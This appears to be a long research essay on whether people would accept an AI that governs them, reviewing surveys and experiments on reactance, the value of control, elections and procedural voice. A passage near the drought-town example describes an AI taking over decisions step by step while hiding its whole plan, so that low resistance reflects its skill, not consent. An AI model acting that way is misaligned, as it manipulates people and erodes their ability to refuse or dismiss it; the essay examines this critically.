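In a 2020 experiment with 572 participants, researchers compared three ways of dividing the European Union's budget: politicians deciding alone, an AI deciding alone, and politicians choosing among an AI's suggestions. Dividing a budget means setting policy, which is very different from administrative work such as processing a tax return. Participants saw the AI deciding alone as illegitimate, and the researchers advised using such systems only to assist or inform politicians. They also warned that people might reject an AI even if it made good decisions through a fair and open process.

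Horvath and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on AI in British public services with 2,143 participants. They varied several features of a service at once to see which ones people cared about. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports that participants were more supportive of accurate, transparent systems whose decisions they could appeal, and less supportive when private companies were involved or data-sharing was opaque.

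In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. On a five-point scale, support for AI that helps members of parliament averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Support for AI that decides for politicians averaged 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan, and nearly four in five British respondents gave it the lowest possible rating. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more open to AI helping politicians. In Japan, but not in Britain, they were also more open to AI replacing politicians.

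However, the two questions differed in more than who decides. One was about AI "supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", which implies an improvement, while the other was about "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", which mentions robots but no improvement. Some of the gap may therefore reflect expected results or the mention of robots. Still, almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest rating to AI that would only help parliamentarians make better decisions.

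Since 2020, researchers have learned more about why people object to AI decisions. Several experiments vary results and control separately, or let people choose a decider with real money at stake, and find little hostility to AI itself. But these experiments concern investments, dates and shared earnings. The British answers from 2024 give no sign that resistance to AI lawmaking has softened.

### How much of the resistance is to AI itself?

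In private decisions, whether the decision-maker is an AI or a human affects acceptance less than whether people can refuse the decision and how good the results are. Schaap and colleagues found no clear preference for humans in most of their comparisons, and where they did find one, it was less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Losing the power to refuse lowered acceptance by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and better results raised it by roughly as much. Even when the algorithm got good results, participants' acceptance of its decision was 0.8 to 1.0 points lower if they could not refuse it, and this gap was no smaller on average than when its results were poor.

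The relative importance of the three factors is much less certain for government, because none of these experiments varied all three in a public decision. Whether the decision-maker is an AI may matter more when the decision is a law or a prison sentence. The power to refuse may matter less, because citizens of a democracy already live under many decisions that they cannot individually refuse. They would lose their share in the collective power to dismiss those who govern them if an AI ruled and could not be removed.

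People may want that share mainly because it helps them get the results they want. Engel (2026) considers this possibility in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Max Planck discussion paper. The paper does not test whether people accept AI deciders. Its one experiment on AI examines the models themselves. Four of them gave different answers about when to sacrifice one person to save five, which is a reason to care which AI decides. But Engel also describes an earlier experiment on taxation that bears on why people want influence.

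Participants in that experiment earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. Most were likely to support some of these organisations but not all. By default, a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay for a system in which their votes counted. The more influence a system gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

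Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted influence mainly as a way to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for its own sake. Most participants believed, correctly, that others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. If that conclusion is right, much of the resistance to losing control might fade under an AI that did what people wanted. But the only alternative to voting was a random draw, so participants never had to choose between a vote and a decider who reliably picked organisations they liked.

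## How a threat to freedom turns people against a good measure

Reactance is the motive to restore a freedom that people feel someone is threatening or taking away. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and it may explain why people are less accepting of a decision they cannot refuse, even when it benefits them. Losing a choice triggers reactance, so even a good measure can provoke it, as can a favour that comes with pressure to return it.

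### From losing a choice to wanting it back

Suppose the AI that runs the drought town's water bans garden hoses. The ban can cause reactance only in residents who believed they were free to use one, meaning they knew they could and felt able to. It takes nothing from someone without a garden. Among the others, the reaction depends on how much the freedom matters to them, so a woman who feeds her family from her vegetable beds will mind more than a neighbour who rinses his car.

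People also tend to resist more when the threat to their freedom is larger. A request to save water puts mild pressure on residents but leaves them the choice, while remotely locking their garden taps removes it. Residents may also see a hose ban as a sign that the AI could restrict baths next. Giving a reason that applies only to the present case, such as an emergency, can weaken this implied threat.

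Reactance then drives people to try to get the freedom back. The most direct way is to water the garden at night. A resident who doesn't dare might encourage a neighbour to do it, or insult the AI, and she may come to value her hose more than she did before. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, gives a real example of direct defiance. After the drinking age rose from 18 to 21, college students who were now under age drank more.

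### Anger and counter-arguments

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from what people did. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed measuring it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, such as arguments against a message. The questionnaire in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, for example, asks whether the message "tried to pressure me", whether it irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angered the viewer, and whether the viewer's thoughts were mostly unfavourable. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this mixture over rival models, according to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*.

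Someone who is angry because a rule is stupid can get the same score on this measure as someone who is angry about losing a choice. Asking separately about the threat to freedom helps tell them apart, but people who dislike a rule for other reasons may also be quicker to call it a threat.

Most of this research compares forceful messages ("you must") with gentle ones ("you could consider"), and the effects are small. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which combines 33 studies, reports that forceful wording has a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. With a correlation of 0.21, a random reader of the forceful message would be angrier than a random reader of the gentle one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

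Anger had a correlation of –0.23 with being persuaded, and negative thoughts had one of –0.18. If forceful wording reduced persuasion only by making people angry, the links from wording to anger and from anger to persuasion would together imply a correlation of about –0.05 between wording and persuasion, which is close to zero. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found that results varied widely. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion in those studies was consistent but weak.

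However, these figures may understate the reactance that government by AI would cause. People can ignore a leaflet that tells them to floss, so it threatens their freedom much less than a binding decision would.

### The detergent ban in Miami

To reduce water pollution, Dade County, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of detergents containing phosphates on 1 January 1972. *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) compared 76 women in Miami with 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. Interviewers spoke to them seven to nine weeks after the ban began. All the women were white, English-speaking mothers from middle-income families who had mainly used phosphate detergents in the previous six months.

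The women rated their usual phosphate detergent on seven qualities, such as whiteness, freshness and stain removal. The Miami women gave it higher average ratings than the Tampa women on all seven. They were also less inclined to agree that government should play an important role in protecting water, or that the law should restrict phosphate detergents, though their average answers to both questions still leaned toward agreement. The ban seems to have weakened their support without turning most of them against the policy.

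Comparing women within Miami is more revealing. One large manufacturer quickly removed the phosphates from all its brands, so its customers could keep buying a familiar name. Other manufacturers were slower, and in *Soap & Detergent Ass'n v. Clark* the industry asked a court for four and a half months to make and distribute compliant products. Everyone in Miami was now using a new formula, but the slower manufacturers' customers also had to change brands, so they had lost more choice.

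| | Phosphate detergent | Phosphate-free detergent |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 8.0 | not rated |
| Miami, kept their brand | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Miami, had to change brand | 8.6 | 7.0 |

*Average rating over the seven qualities, on an 11-point scale, calculated from the figures in Mazis.*

The women who had to change brands thought worse of the phosphate-free product, and 71% of them believed it was more expensive to use, compared with 30% of those who kept their brand. About a third said they needed more detergent for each wash, while hardly any of the others said this.

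Reactance fits these results, but other explanations do too. The Miami women had just tried a weaker product, which could have made them appreciate the old one. A familiar label might also make a detergent seem better, even when no one has lost a freedom. Mazis considered the comparison between the two Miami groups the stronger evidence, because ratings did not differ significantly between brands of phosphate-free detergent. That makes it less likely that some women ended up with a worse product, but it does not rule out the effect of a familiar name. The two Miami groups also rated the forbidden detergent almost equally, although under the theory, those who lost more should want it more. Mazis suggested that satisfied customers had little room to raise their ratings.

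Some households illegally brought in phosphate detergent from neighbouring counties, and others had stocked up before the ban. Mazis made no prediction about either group because they may already have been unusually fond of phosphates.

The ban was well meant, but it may not have been a good measure. Chicago Booth's *Why Phosphate Bans Aren't Likely to Improve Water Quality* reports research by Keiser suggesting that local bans on consumer products make little difference in much of the United States, because agriculture accounts for almost all phosphate use. This research does not show how the ban affected Miami's water in 1972, but a woman who doubted the policy could have been making a sound judgement that researchers studying reactance might mistake for resentment.

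### People who would have agreed freely

Compulsory vaccination provoked revolts in the nineteenth century, and COVID-19 let researchers study reactions to it in detail. In spring 2020, Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, asked 4,799 Germans how far they would agree to take five precautions: using a contact-tracing app, getting vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask. They answered first as if the government strongly recommended the precautions and then as if it enforced them.

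On average, enforcement did not increase agreement with any of the five precautions, though it could have, since many people are happy to do their part once they know that others must do theirs. It made no clear difference for masks and travel, and it lowered agreement for the other three. The fall was largest for the app, which 36% fully agreed to use if it was voluntary but only 18% if it was compulsory. The voluntary figure was realistic, since about 37% of people with suitable phones downloaded the government's voluntary app within six weeks of its launch.

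Economists call this motivational crowding out, meaning that a penalty or an order weakens a motive people already had. Reactance is one possible cause, and Schmelz and Bowles (2021) describe two others in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*. An order may stop people from thinking of vaccination as a moral choice, so that they no longer get the satisfaction of doing it for others. People may also infer from the order that the vaccine is something nobody would want, or that the government does not trust them.

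Some evidence suggests that ordering people to do something weakens their moral motive for doing it. People who described themselves as more willing to help others were also more willing than others to be vaccinated voluntarily, but not when vaccination was compulsory. An AI that forced everyone to be considerate might therefore lose the most goodwill among the most considerate people.

Schmelz and Bowles interviewed 2,653 of the same Germans again that autumn. The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated under a mandate had fallen from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Willingness to be vaccinated voluntarily had hardly changed. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports that, among people who answered all three surveys, opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29% to 43%, then fell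 to 32% by May 2021.

Only 3.3% of that group opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, but 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination in all three. Three quarters of those who consistently opposed compulsion had said at least once that they would be willing to be vaccinated if the choice were theirs. A mandate puts the cooperation of these people, about 12% of the whole group, at risk.

Timing affects how many such people there are. By summer 2021, most willing Germans had been vaccinated. Schmelz and Bowles estimated that a mandate would then have won over nearly as many undecided people as it put off, so attitudes among the unvaccinated would have changed very little overall.

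### Anger at a mandate, and obedience to it

In June 2020, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues randomly assigned 993 Germans to imagine either a voluntary or a compulsory vaccination policy (*Vaccination policy reactance*, 2021). Reactance averaged 2.54 out of 7 under the voluntary policy and 3.44 under the compulsory one. Opponents of mandates were much angrier when they imagined the compulsory policy, while supporters were angrier when they imagined the voluntary one. Explaining how high vaccination rates protect public health or the economy reduced opponents' reactance to a mandate, but most of it remained.

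Participants who felt more reactance were also less willing to have a voluntary flu shot, which suggests that people may respond to losing one freedom by asserting another. But this link is a correlation, and its effect on average intentions was slight. The estimates imply that the mandate lowered flu-shot intentions by about 0.2 points through reactance and raised them by about 0.2 points in other ways, leaving them almost unchanged overall, although the rise could be due to chance.

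People can also resent being denied something they want. In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) asked Germans and Americans to imagine either compulsory vaccination or a wait for a scarce vaccine. The mandate mostly angered people who did not want the vaccine, while the shortage mostly angered those who did. This seems to conflict with the finding that compulsion puts off willing people, but both can be true if most willing people barely mind a mandate and a minority mind it a great deal.

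Other experiments found that requiring a measure makes people more willing to comply. In April 2021, Albarracin, Jung and colleagues asked a representative sample of 606 Americans to imagine that their employer wanted them vaccinated against a new disease (*Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, 2021). Their intention to get vaccinated averaged 3.59 out of 5 when the employer required it and 3.36 when the employer left the choice to them. The requirement raised intentions about as much among people who are generally prone to reactance, although these people felt, if anything, less of a duty to be vaccinated when it was required.

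Albarracin and colleagues asked what people would do, presumably with a job at stake, which is close to asking about compliance. Schmelz deliberately left aside whether people would obey and asked how far they agreed with having the injection, which is closer to acceptance. A mandate can raise compliance while lowering acceptance. Some of Schmelz's respondents may also have answered in protest against the mandate while remaining just as willing to have the injection.

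An AI with full control of the water valves would still depend on residents to say honestly how many people live in each house and who is ill. If its orders made them resentful, they might answer less honestly, and the AI would then have worse information about where the water should go.

### Trust and belief in the results

People who distrusted the German government were more averse to enforcement of all five precautions Schmelz studied. An order is more alarming when it comes from an authority people distrust, because they have less reason to think the authority will stop at that order. Yet people who trusted their fellow citizens more were also more averse to enforcement. They may have thought that others would cooperate anyway, which would make an order unnecessary and insulting.

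Trust probably affects support for compulsory vaccination, because support fell more among people whose own trust in public institutions had declined. But the effect was less than a third as large as a simple comparison of trusting and distrusting people would suggest. Average trust stayed high that autumn, so a general loss of trust cannot explain the growing opposition.

People's experience of government also affects how they react to enforcement. Germans who had grown up in communist East Germany were less averse to it than West Germans, especially if they were at least 20 when the Berlin Wall fell. They may have become used to coercion. If so, their milder reaction is weak evidence about whether coercion was justified.

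Believing that a measure works can also reduce resistance, but only for some measures. In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) surveyed 3,306 Germans about climate rules and found that enforcement reduced agreement 52% more than it did for COVID-19 rules. For example, 43% fully agreed to keep their living room at 21°C or below if this was voluntary, but only 15% if the government enforced it. The best predictor of aversion to enforcement was the feeling that a rule "restricts my freedom", although no rule made a majority feel this way.

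People who believed that a climate rule was effective usually minded enforcement less, perhaps because it seemed less pointless. But disliking a rule could also lead people to doubt that it works. A keen driver, for example, has a motive to believe that banning cars from the city centre achieves nothing. For limits on meat and home heating, people who believed the rule was effective or trusted institutions did not mind enforcement any less. If these attitudes are typical, a benevolent AI could reduce resistance to its traffic rules by proving that they work, but proof would do much less to reduce resistance to rules about what people eat.

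### Does it matter that the order comes from a machine?

Reactance theory gives reasons to expect either less or more resistance to rule by AI than to rule by people. People react more strongly when they sense an intention to influence them, and a machine may seem to have no such intention. But a source is more threatening when it has expertise and power over a person, and a governing AI would have a great deal of both.

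The evidence does not settle whether people react more strongly to a threat to their freedom from an AI or from a person. According to kksgandhi's *Psychological Reactance Overview-Steindl*, a 2015 review by Steindl and colleagues rates a person as more threatening than a robot. But a robot that gives advice cannot enforce it. In the British experiments on investing and dating, losing the power to refuse lowered acceptance by a similar amount whether an algorithm or a human expert made the decision. Those experiments measured acceptance, and people might be equally unwilling to accept two decisions but much angrier about one of them.

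Machines can provoke reactance. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment with about 500 people on changes to smart thermostat settings, participants reported less anger and fewer negative thoughts when they received a reason for the change. An AI could easily explain each of its decisions. However, no human changed the temperature in the experiment, so it cannot show whether people would have minded a change less if a human had made it.

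### Many small freedoms, one at a time

An AI could take over a society's decisions in small steps. In the drought town, it could ban hoses one year, set laundry hours the next and later choose what people plant. Each of these freedoms is fairly unimportant, so the theory predicts little reactance to losing any one of them.

It also predicts more reactance when people lose a larger share of their freedoms. Suppose residents feel free to make 100 everyday decisions and the AI takes over one a month. The first is 1% of their freedoms. If they judge each loss against the freedoms they still have, the 51st is 2% and the 91st is 10%, so resistance should begin weakly and grow. But the evidence for this prediction is thin. *Don't Tread on Me* cites one early study that supports it and one that does not.

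People might also stop noticing the choices they lose. In the theory, a freedom matters only while people believe they have it and feel able to use it. Children who grow up with set laundry hours will not feel that anyone took a choice from them, and adults who have forgotten how to plan a garden may no longer want to. Resistance could then stay low until very few choices were left.

The pace of change matters too, because anger about one restriction can carry over to the next. In *The reactive spiral* (2024), 130 participants did either a writing task designed to provoke reactance or a harmless one, and then read about an unrelated restriction on their choices. When the restriction was severe, those who were already annoyed felt angrier and more threatened by it, but they were not significantly more inclined to complain to the university president. An AI that spaced out its changes would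 give people's anger time to fade.

The implied threat could upset this calm. Once residents see the rules on hoses, laundry and planting as one series, they may react to the restrictions they expect next. This is more likely when a single AI makes all the decisions than when separate offices do, because each new rule is evidence of what the same decision-maker will do later. The theory doesn't predict when people will notice the pattern, so a long quiet period could end abruptly over something minor.

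An AI that wanted to spare people distress would have a reason to introduce changes slowly, explain each one and never mention the whole plan. If people then showed little reactance, that would reflect how skilfully the AI had introduced the changes, and would be little evidence of whether they would have agreed to the whole plan.

Reactance can also fade because people give up. The drive to restore a freedom tends to be stronger when restoring it seems moderately difficult than when it seems impossible, and repeated failure can lead to helplessness. Other research suggests that people may talk themselves into approving of a restriction once it is final. If an AI that nobody can dismiss bans the use of hoses, an inspector who finds every hose switched off cannot tell whether the residents accept the ban or have stopped hoping to change it.

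## How much people will give up to decide for themselves

Economists measure how much people value making a decision themselves by letting them keep it only if they accept lower expected earnings. The expected payoff a person gives up to decide personally, instead of leaving the decision to someone else, is that person's control premium. This is a more direct measure of what a choice is worth to people than their anger at losing it, because reactance can make someone furious about losing a freedom they would have sold for five pounds.

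It is hard to measure how much people value deciding for themselves, because they may want control for other reasons. They may mainly want results they like, as in the tax experiment that Engel described. They might also overrate their own judgement or fear the risks that someone else would take on their behalf. A competent and benevolent AI would remove most of these reasons, so the question is whether people would still give something up to keep control.

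### Putting a price on a decision

In 2011, economists in Zurich had 104 participants, mostly students, play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, started with the right to run a project and could pass that right to the other player, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other usually better for the agent. That player also decided how much effort to put in. Each unit of effort raised the chance of success by one percentage point but cost the player points, which the researchers later converted into money.

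To hand over the project, the principal stated the minimum effort she would accept from the agent. The agent had already committed to an effort she didn't know, so she had no reason to misstate her minimum. She could lose an agent she would have been glad to use if she set it too high, or get stuck with one she didn't want if she set it too low. Her minimum was therefore the effort at which she valued keeping the decision and handing it over equally.

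In one round, success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, while failure paid 100. If she kept the decision, her most profitable effort was 60, which cost her 36 points and gave her a 60% chance of success. She would end up with 184 points if she succeeded and 64 if she failed, an average of 136. If she gave the decision to an agent who put in an effort of 40 and chose his own preferred version, she would also average 136. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore ask for 40.

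Suppose she asks for 70. An agent who exactly meets that condition gives her a 70% chance of 190 points and a 30% chance of 100, for an average of 163. She seems to give up as much as 27 points for control, but she may have other motives. She may enjoy a gamble, since keeping the decision was the riskier option, and she may also want to spare the agent the cost of so much effort.

To rule out such motives, the researchers later turned each principal's two options into plain lotteries, with the same odds and the same payoffs for her and another participant. They presented the lotteries from all ten rounds in shuffled order, without mentioning the game. For each lottery, she stated her *certainty equivalent*, the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place. Someone who would trade a 50% chance of £10 for a sure £4, but no less, has a certainty equivalent of £4. A computer then drew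 a sure payment at random. She received it if it was at least as large as her figure, and otherwise she played the lottery. Her figure affected whether she received the payment but not its size, so it was in her interest to state her true minimum.

Suppose she says the lottery that matches keeping the decision is worth 125 points to her, and the one that matches handing it over is worth 150. She values the second lottery 25 points more when no decision is attached. But in the game she treated keeping the decision and handing it over as equally good, so keeping it must have been worth 25 points to her. Her taste for risk and her concern for the other player cannot explain the gap, because they affect both figures.

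The experiment found that people value decision rights for their own sake, beyond what the rights earn them. Other researchers repeated it in France and Japan and looked for the motive. Neither a desire for power over the other player nor a desire for independence from them explained the result. This counts slightly against the view that people pay for control mainly to escape another's will.

### Betting on oneself

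Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure how much money people would give up to keep control. Participants previewed logic questions and estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer each one correctly. They then repeatedly chose between a bet that paid $20 if they got a question right and one that paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. By their own estimates, betting on themselves offered the higher expected earnings in 56.4% of choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from these bets to keep control.

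Overconfidence cannot explain that gap, because the researchers used each person's own estimates. An earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), reports that giving participants more information about their partner made little difference, so uncertainty about the partner probably doesn't explain the gap either. It also reports that individual premiums differed from the average. The most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would pay to avoid depending on themselves.

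These participants also paid to have their income depend on their own answer rather than someone else's, which is slightly different from paying to make a decision. A resident of the drought town might miss having a say over the water without wanting her supply to depend on how well she forecasts rain.

### Turning down a better adviser

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), fifty people repeatedly picked one of two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. The outcomes were random, so participants were right half the time whatever they did. After 120 practice rounds, they could delegate each choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they saw beforehand.

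Delegating was the more profitable option in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29%. When the algorithm offered the better expected payoff, they still chose for themselves 47% of the time in rounds with gains and 48% in rounds with losses. When choosing for themselves had the better expected payoff, they delegated only about 5% of the time.

In the rounds with gains, choosing for oneself paid £5 on average. Participants were typically indifferent between choosing and delegating to the algorithm only when its expected payoff reached £8.15, the same as that of a free adviser who is right about 82% of the time. The difference of £3.15 is the control premium, which falls to £2.50 after allowing for participants' belief that they were right 57% of the time. They actually lost much less, about 71p a round, because in many rounds the algorithm was no better than they were.

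Participants also estimated accurately how often they had made the right choice about delegating. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer that they knowingly paid for control. But some of their reluctance to delegate could have been a dislike of fees. The experiment had no human adviser to compare with the algorithm, so it cannot separate a wish to choose from distrust of algorithms. Choosing a shape also takes only a second or two, and people may be happier to delegate a decision that takes much longer, such as choosing a pension.

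Other experiments suggest that people do not always want to decide. In the shape experiment, the premium was at least as large for losses as for gains. But *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) found that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses, and that people would give up choice to limit a loss. *Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2013), an experiment with 130 participants, found that people to whom someone else could delegate a decision considered it a burden.

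### A small adjustment is enough

People can become much more willing to use an algorithm if they keep a little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 participants to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned them more money.

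When participants could not change the model's predictions, only 32% chose to use the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately and earned more, because fewer of them relied on their own judgement, which was worse than the model's.

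A second study, with 816 participants, tested how much control people needed. When they could not adjust the model's predictions, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the predictions by only 1.33 on average. A further experiment found that people also preferred another person's predictions when they could modify them, so the effect is not limited to machines.

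*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to have helped produce a result, which would explain why a very small contribution is enough. The bets on quiz answers also fit that idea.

Small adjustments could make people more willing to accept a superior AI without giving them more power over its main decisions, which should make us a little suspicious. If the AI in the drought town let every household raise or lower its ration by 2%, using almost no extra water, it might win over many residents who would otherwise have opposed it. They would have no more power than before to change how it divides the water or to dismiss it. However, everyone in the first two studies could reject the model altogether, so small adjustments might do much less to reconcile people to an AI they cannot refuse.

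### What would people take for their vote?

Private choices are an imperfect guide to how much people value self-government, where each person shares control with millions of others. One experiment gave decision rights to teams instead of individuals. Teams that reached decisions smoothly placed much less intrinsic value on holding the right, often none that the researchers could detect, while teams that quarrelled placed a very high value on it. If that carries over to politics, people may care most about keeping collective control when they disagree about how to use it, which is also when an impartial AI might seem most useful.

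Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, tried to measure how much people value democracy. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States using a *conjoint experiment*, in which respondents compare options whose features vary at random. The options were societies that differed in whether people chose the national government through free elections, whether there was public health care, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, how unequal incomes were, how rich the country was and how much the respondent would earn. Each respondent saw seven pairs of societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10.

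Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a society's rating. Dividing the effect of free elections by the effect of personal income gives the extra income that would make up for losing free elections. This extra income was 168% of the average national income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France, so a typical respondent's income would have to roughly triple in all three countries.

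These prices are much less precise than they look. Respondents saw incomes ranging only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, and the researchers extended the effect of these small differences in a straight line to sums about four to five times as large as the whole range. If each extra euro matters less than the one before, the true price is higher. But if respondents hardly noticed small differences in income while comparing six features at once, the estimate is too high. In Brazil and France, the price of free elections is also nearer 400% of the average income when calculated from which societies people chose rather than how they rated them.

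These are also stated preferences, as in the polls about AI rule, so respondents gave up nothing by answering. A conjoint design makes the respectable answer less obvious, because many other features of the options vary at the same time, but the trade is still hypothetical.

The price people put on democracy is also hard to apply to benevolent AI governance, because a respondent who reads that a society has no free elections will probably imagine a dictator with censors and secret police. Much of that price may be what people would pay to avoid bad rulers, and a benevolent AI would by assumption not be one. Unlike the Zurich experiment, this measure does not separate the value of deciding from the value of the result.

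The survey also found that some people would give up elections for better results. About three quarters of respondents preferred the democracy when the two societies were otherwise alike. But a slight majority in France preferred the society without elections if it provided public health care and rewarded effort while the democracy did neither. Brazilians and Americans required much more. Most Americans chose the society without elections only when it also had a more equal distribution of income and incomes several times as high. Around a fifth of respondents leaned against democracy from the start, most of them weakly.

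### Handing decisions to AI assistants

This may seem inconsistent with how people use AI. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation*, people already rely on software for many judgements, such as which films to watch on Netflix or whom to date on OkCupid. Many people now use AI agents too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in late 2025, has over 370,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes growing numbers of people outsourcing parts of their judgement to AI, with young people apparently more willing to take its guidance on important matters.

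People who delegate a task to AI often want to keep some control over it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks an agent could do for them. They were most willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and work. Many were happy for an agent to do most of a task as long as they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. People who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated.

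Wheeler and colleagues review earlier research with similar findings. By 2025, more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations were unrelated to work, and many asked for practical guidance. That year, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and most wanted more control over how it was used in their own lives. An audit of 844 work tasks found that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

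Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would delegate. *The social consequences of AI delegation* notes that few studies observe whether people rely on AI in consequential decisions. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an interface that lets researchers record whether users perform an operation themselves or give it to an agent. Observation matters because users may keep the power to decide without using it, as officials do when they approve whatever an AI adviser proposes.

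The popularity of AI assistants is compatible with experiments in which people gave up money to keep control of decisions. Keeping control in those experiments usually took little work, whereas deciding in daily life takes time and attention, which an assistant saves. A person who lets an AI agent book her flights also chose the agent, can overrule it and can stop using it at any time. Her willingness to delegate is good evidence that people do not insist on making every decision, but weak evidence that they would accept an AI they had not chosen and could not dismiss.

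### If the AI is much better

| What people would give up | How much more the alternative had to offer |
|---|---|
| A bet on their own quiz answer | 8–15% |
| A choice between two shapes, for gains | 63%, or about 44% allowing for overconfidence |
| Free national elections | 168–236% |

*The extra payoff at which the average participant would give up control, as a share of average earnings, the payoff from choosing personally and average national income respectively. Calculated from Owens and colleagues, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues and Adserà and colleagues.*

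The three figures measure different things, so they cannot be placed on one scale, but each is finite. If an AI doubled the return on people's savings, the gain would exceed both private premiums, and most people would probably let it invest for them, so nobody would have to impose it. Those with an unusually high premium could keep choosing their own shares and bear the cost.

If an AI makes only slightly better decisions than people do, taking those decisions away could leave people worse off by their own standards. Owens and colleagues note that money lost through overconfidence clearly reduces welfare, but that the effect on welfare is less clear when people forgo money because they prefer control. If welfare means satisfied preferences, a competent AI would have to weigh the value people place on control against any improvement it could make, and would leave them many decisions that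 it could make a little better. An AI that measured welfare only by health and income would take over those decisions and record an improvement.

Making people richer might not reduce the amount of money they would want in exchange for giving up elections. Brazilians would have wanted about $2,100 more a month and Americans about $13,200, after adjusting for differences in prices. These amounts were fairly close as a share of average income. If the same holds as a country grows richer, an AI that doubled everyone's income would then have to offer them roughly twice as much money to give up elections.

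When people keep control of a public decision, unlike a private one, others must share the resulting losses. Suppose the AI in the drought town would supply 30% more usable water than the council. Sixty percent of residents would forgo that water to keep the council, and the rest would not. If the majority gets its way, the other residents, the laundry's staff and the hospital's patients all lose the extra water to preserve control that they value less. If someone imposes the AI, the majority loses control that it values more than the extra water. As the AI's advantage grows, fewer residents will want to keep the council, but each year that they succeed will deprive their neighbours of more water.

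## What being heard adds, and how it weighs against the result

If whoever runs the drought town's water hears the residents before deciding, those who lose out may find the decision easier to accept. This chance to put one's view to the decision-maker, with or without power over the result, is called voice. An AI could offer more voice than any council because it could listen to every resident for as long as they wanted to talk.

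### Two reasons to want a hearing

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of running a trial. People tended to prefer trials in which the two sides present their own evidence over those in which the judge investigates, even though the judge decides in both. Thibaut and Walker argued that people prefer this because controlling what the judge hears gives them a better chance of getting the result they think fair.

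Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they infer it from how authorities in those groups treat them. A judge who listens carefully shows a defendant that he counts as a member of the community, whatever the sentence.

The difference matters if an AI knows the town so well that it can predict what each resident would say. Residents who want a hearing only to influence the decision lose nothing when the AI skips it, because it has already taken their views into account. Those who also want a sign of their standing may still mind not being asked.

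Both accounts predict that people will like speaking before a decision, but only the second predicts that they will also value speaking once the decision is final. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 students who worked towards a target on a scheduling task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target. Others were asked for their opinion after learning that the target would not change. The rest had no chance to give one.

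Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change it still thought the procedure fairer than did those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking, so both accounts seem partly right. People value an honest hearing even when it can't change the result, but they value it more when it might.

### Does fair treatment make people obey?

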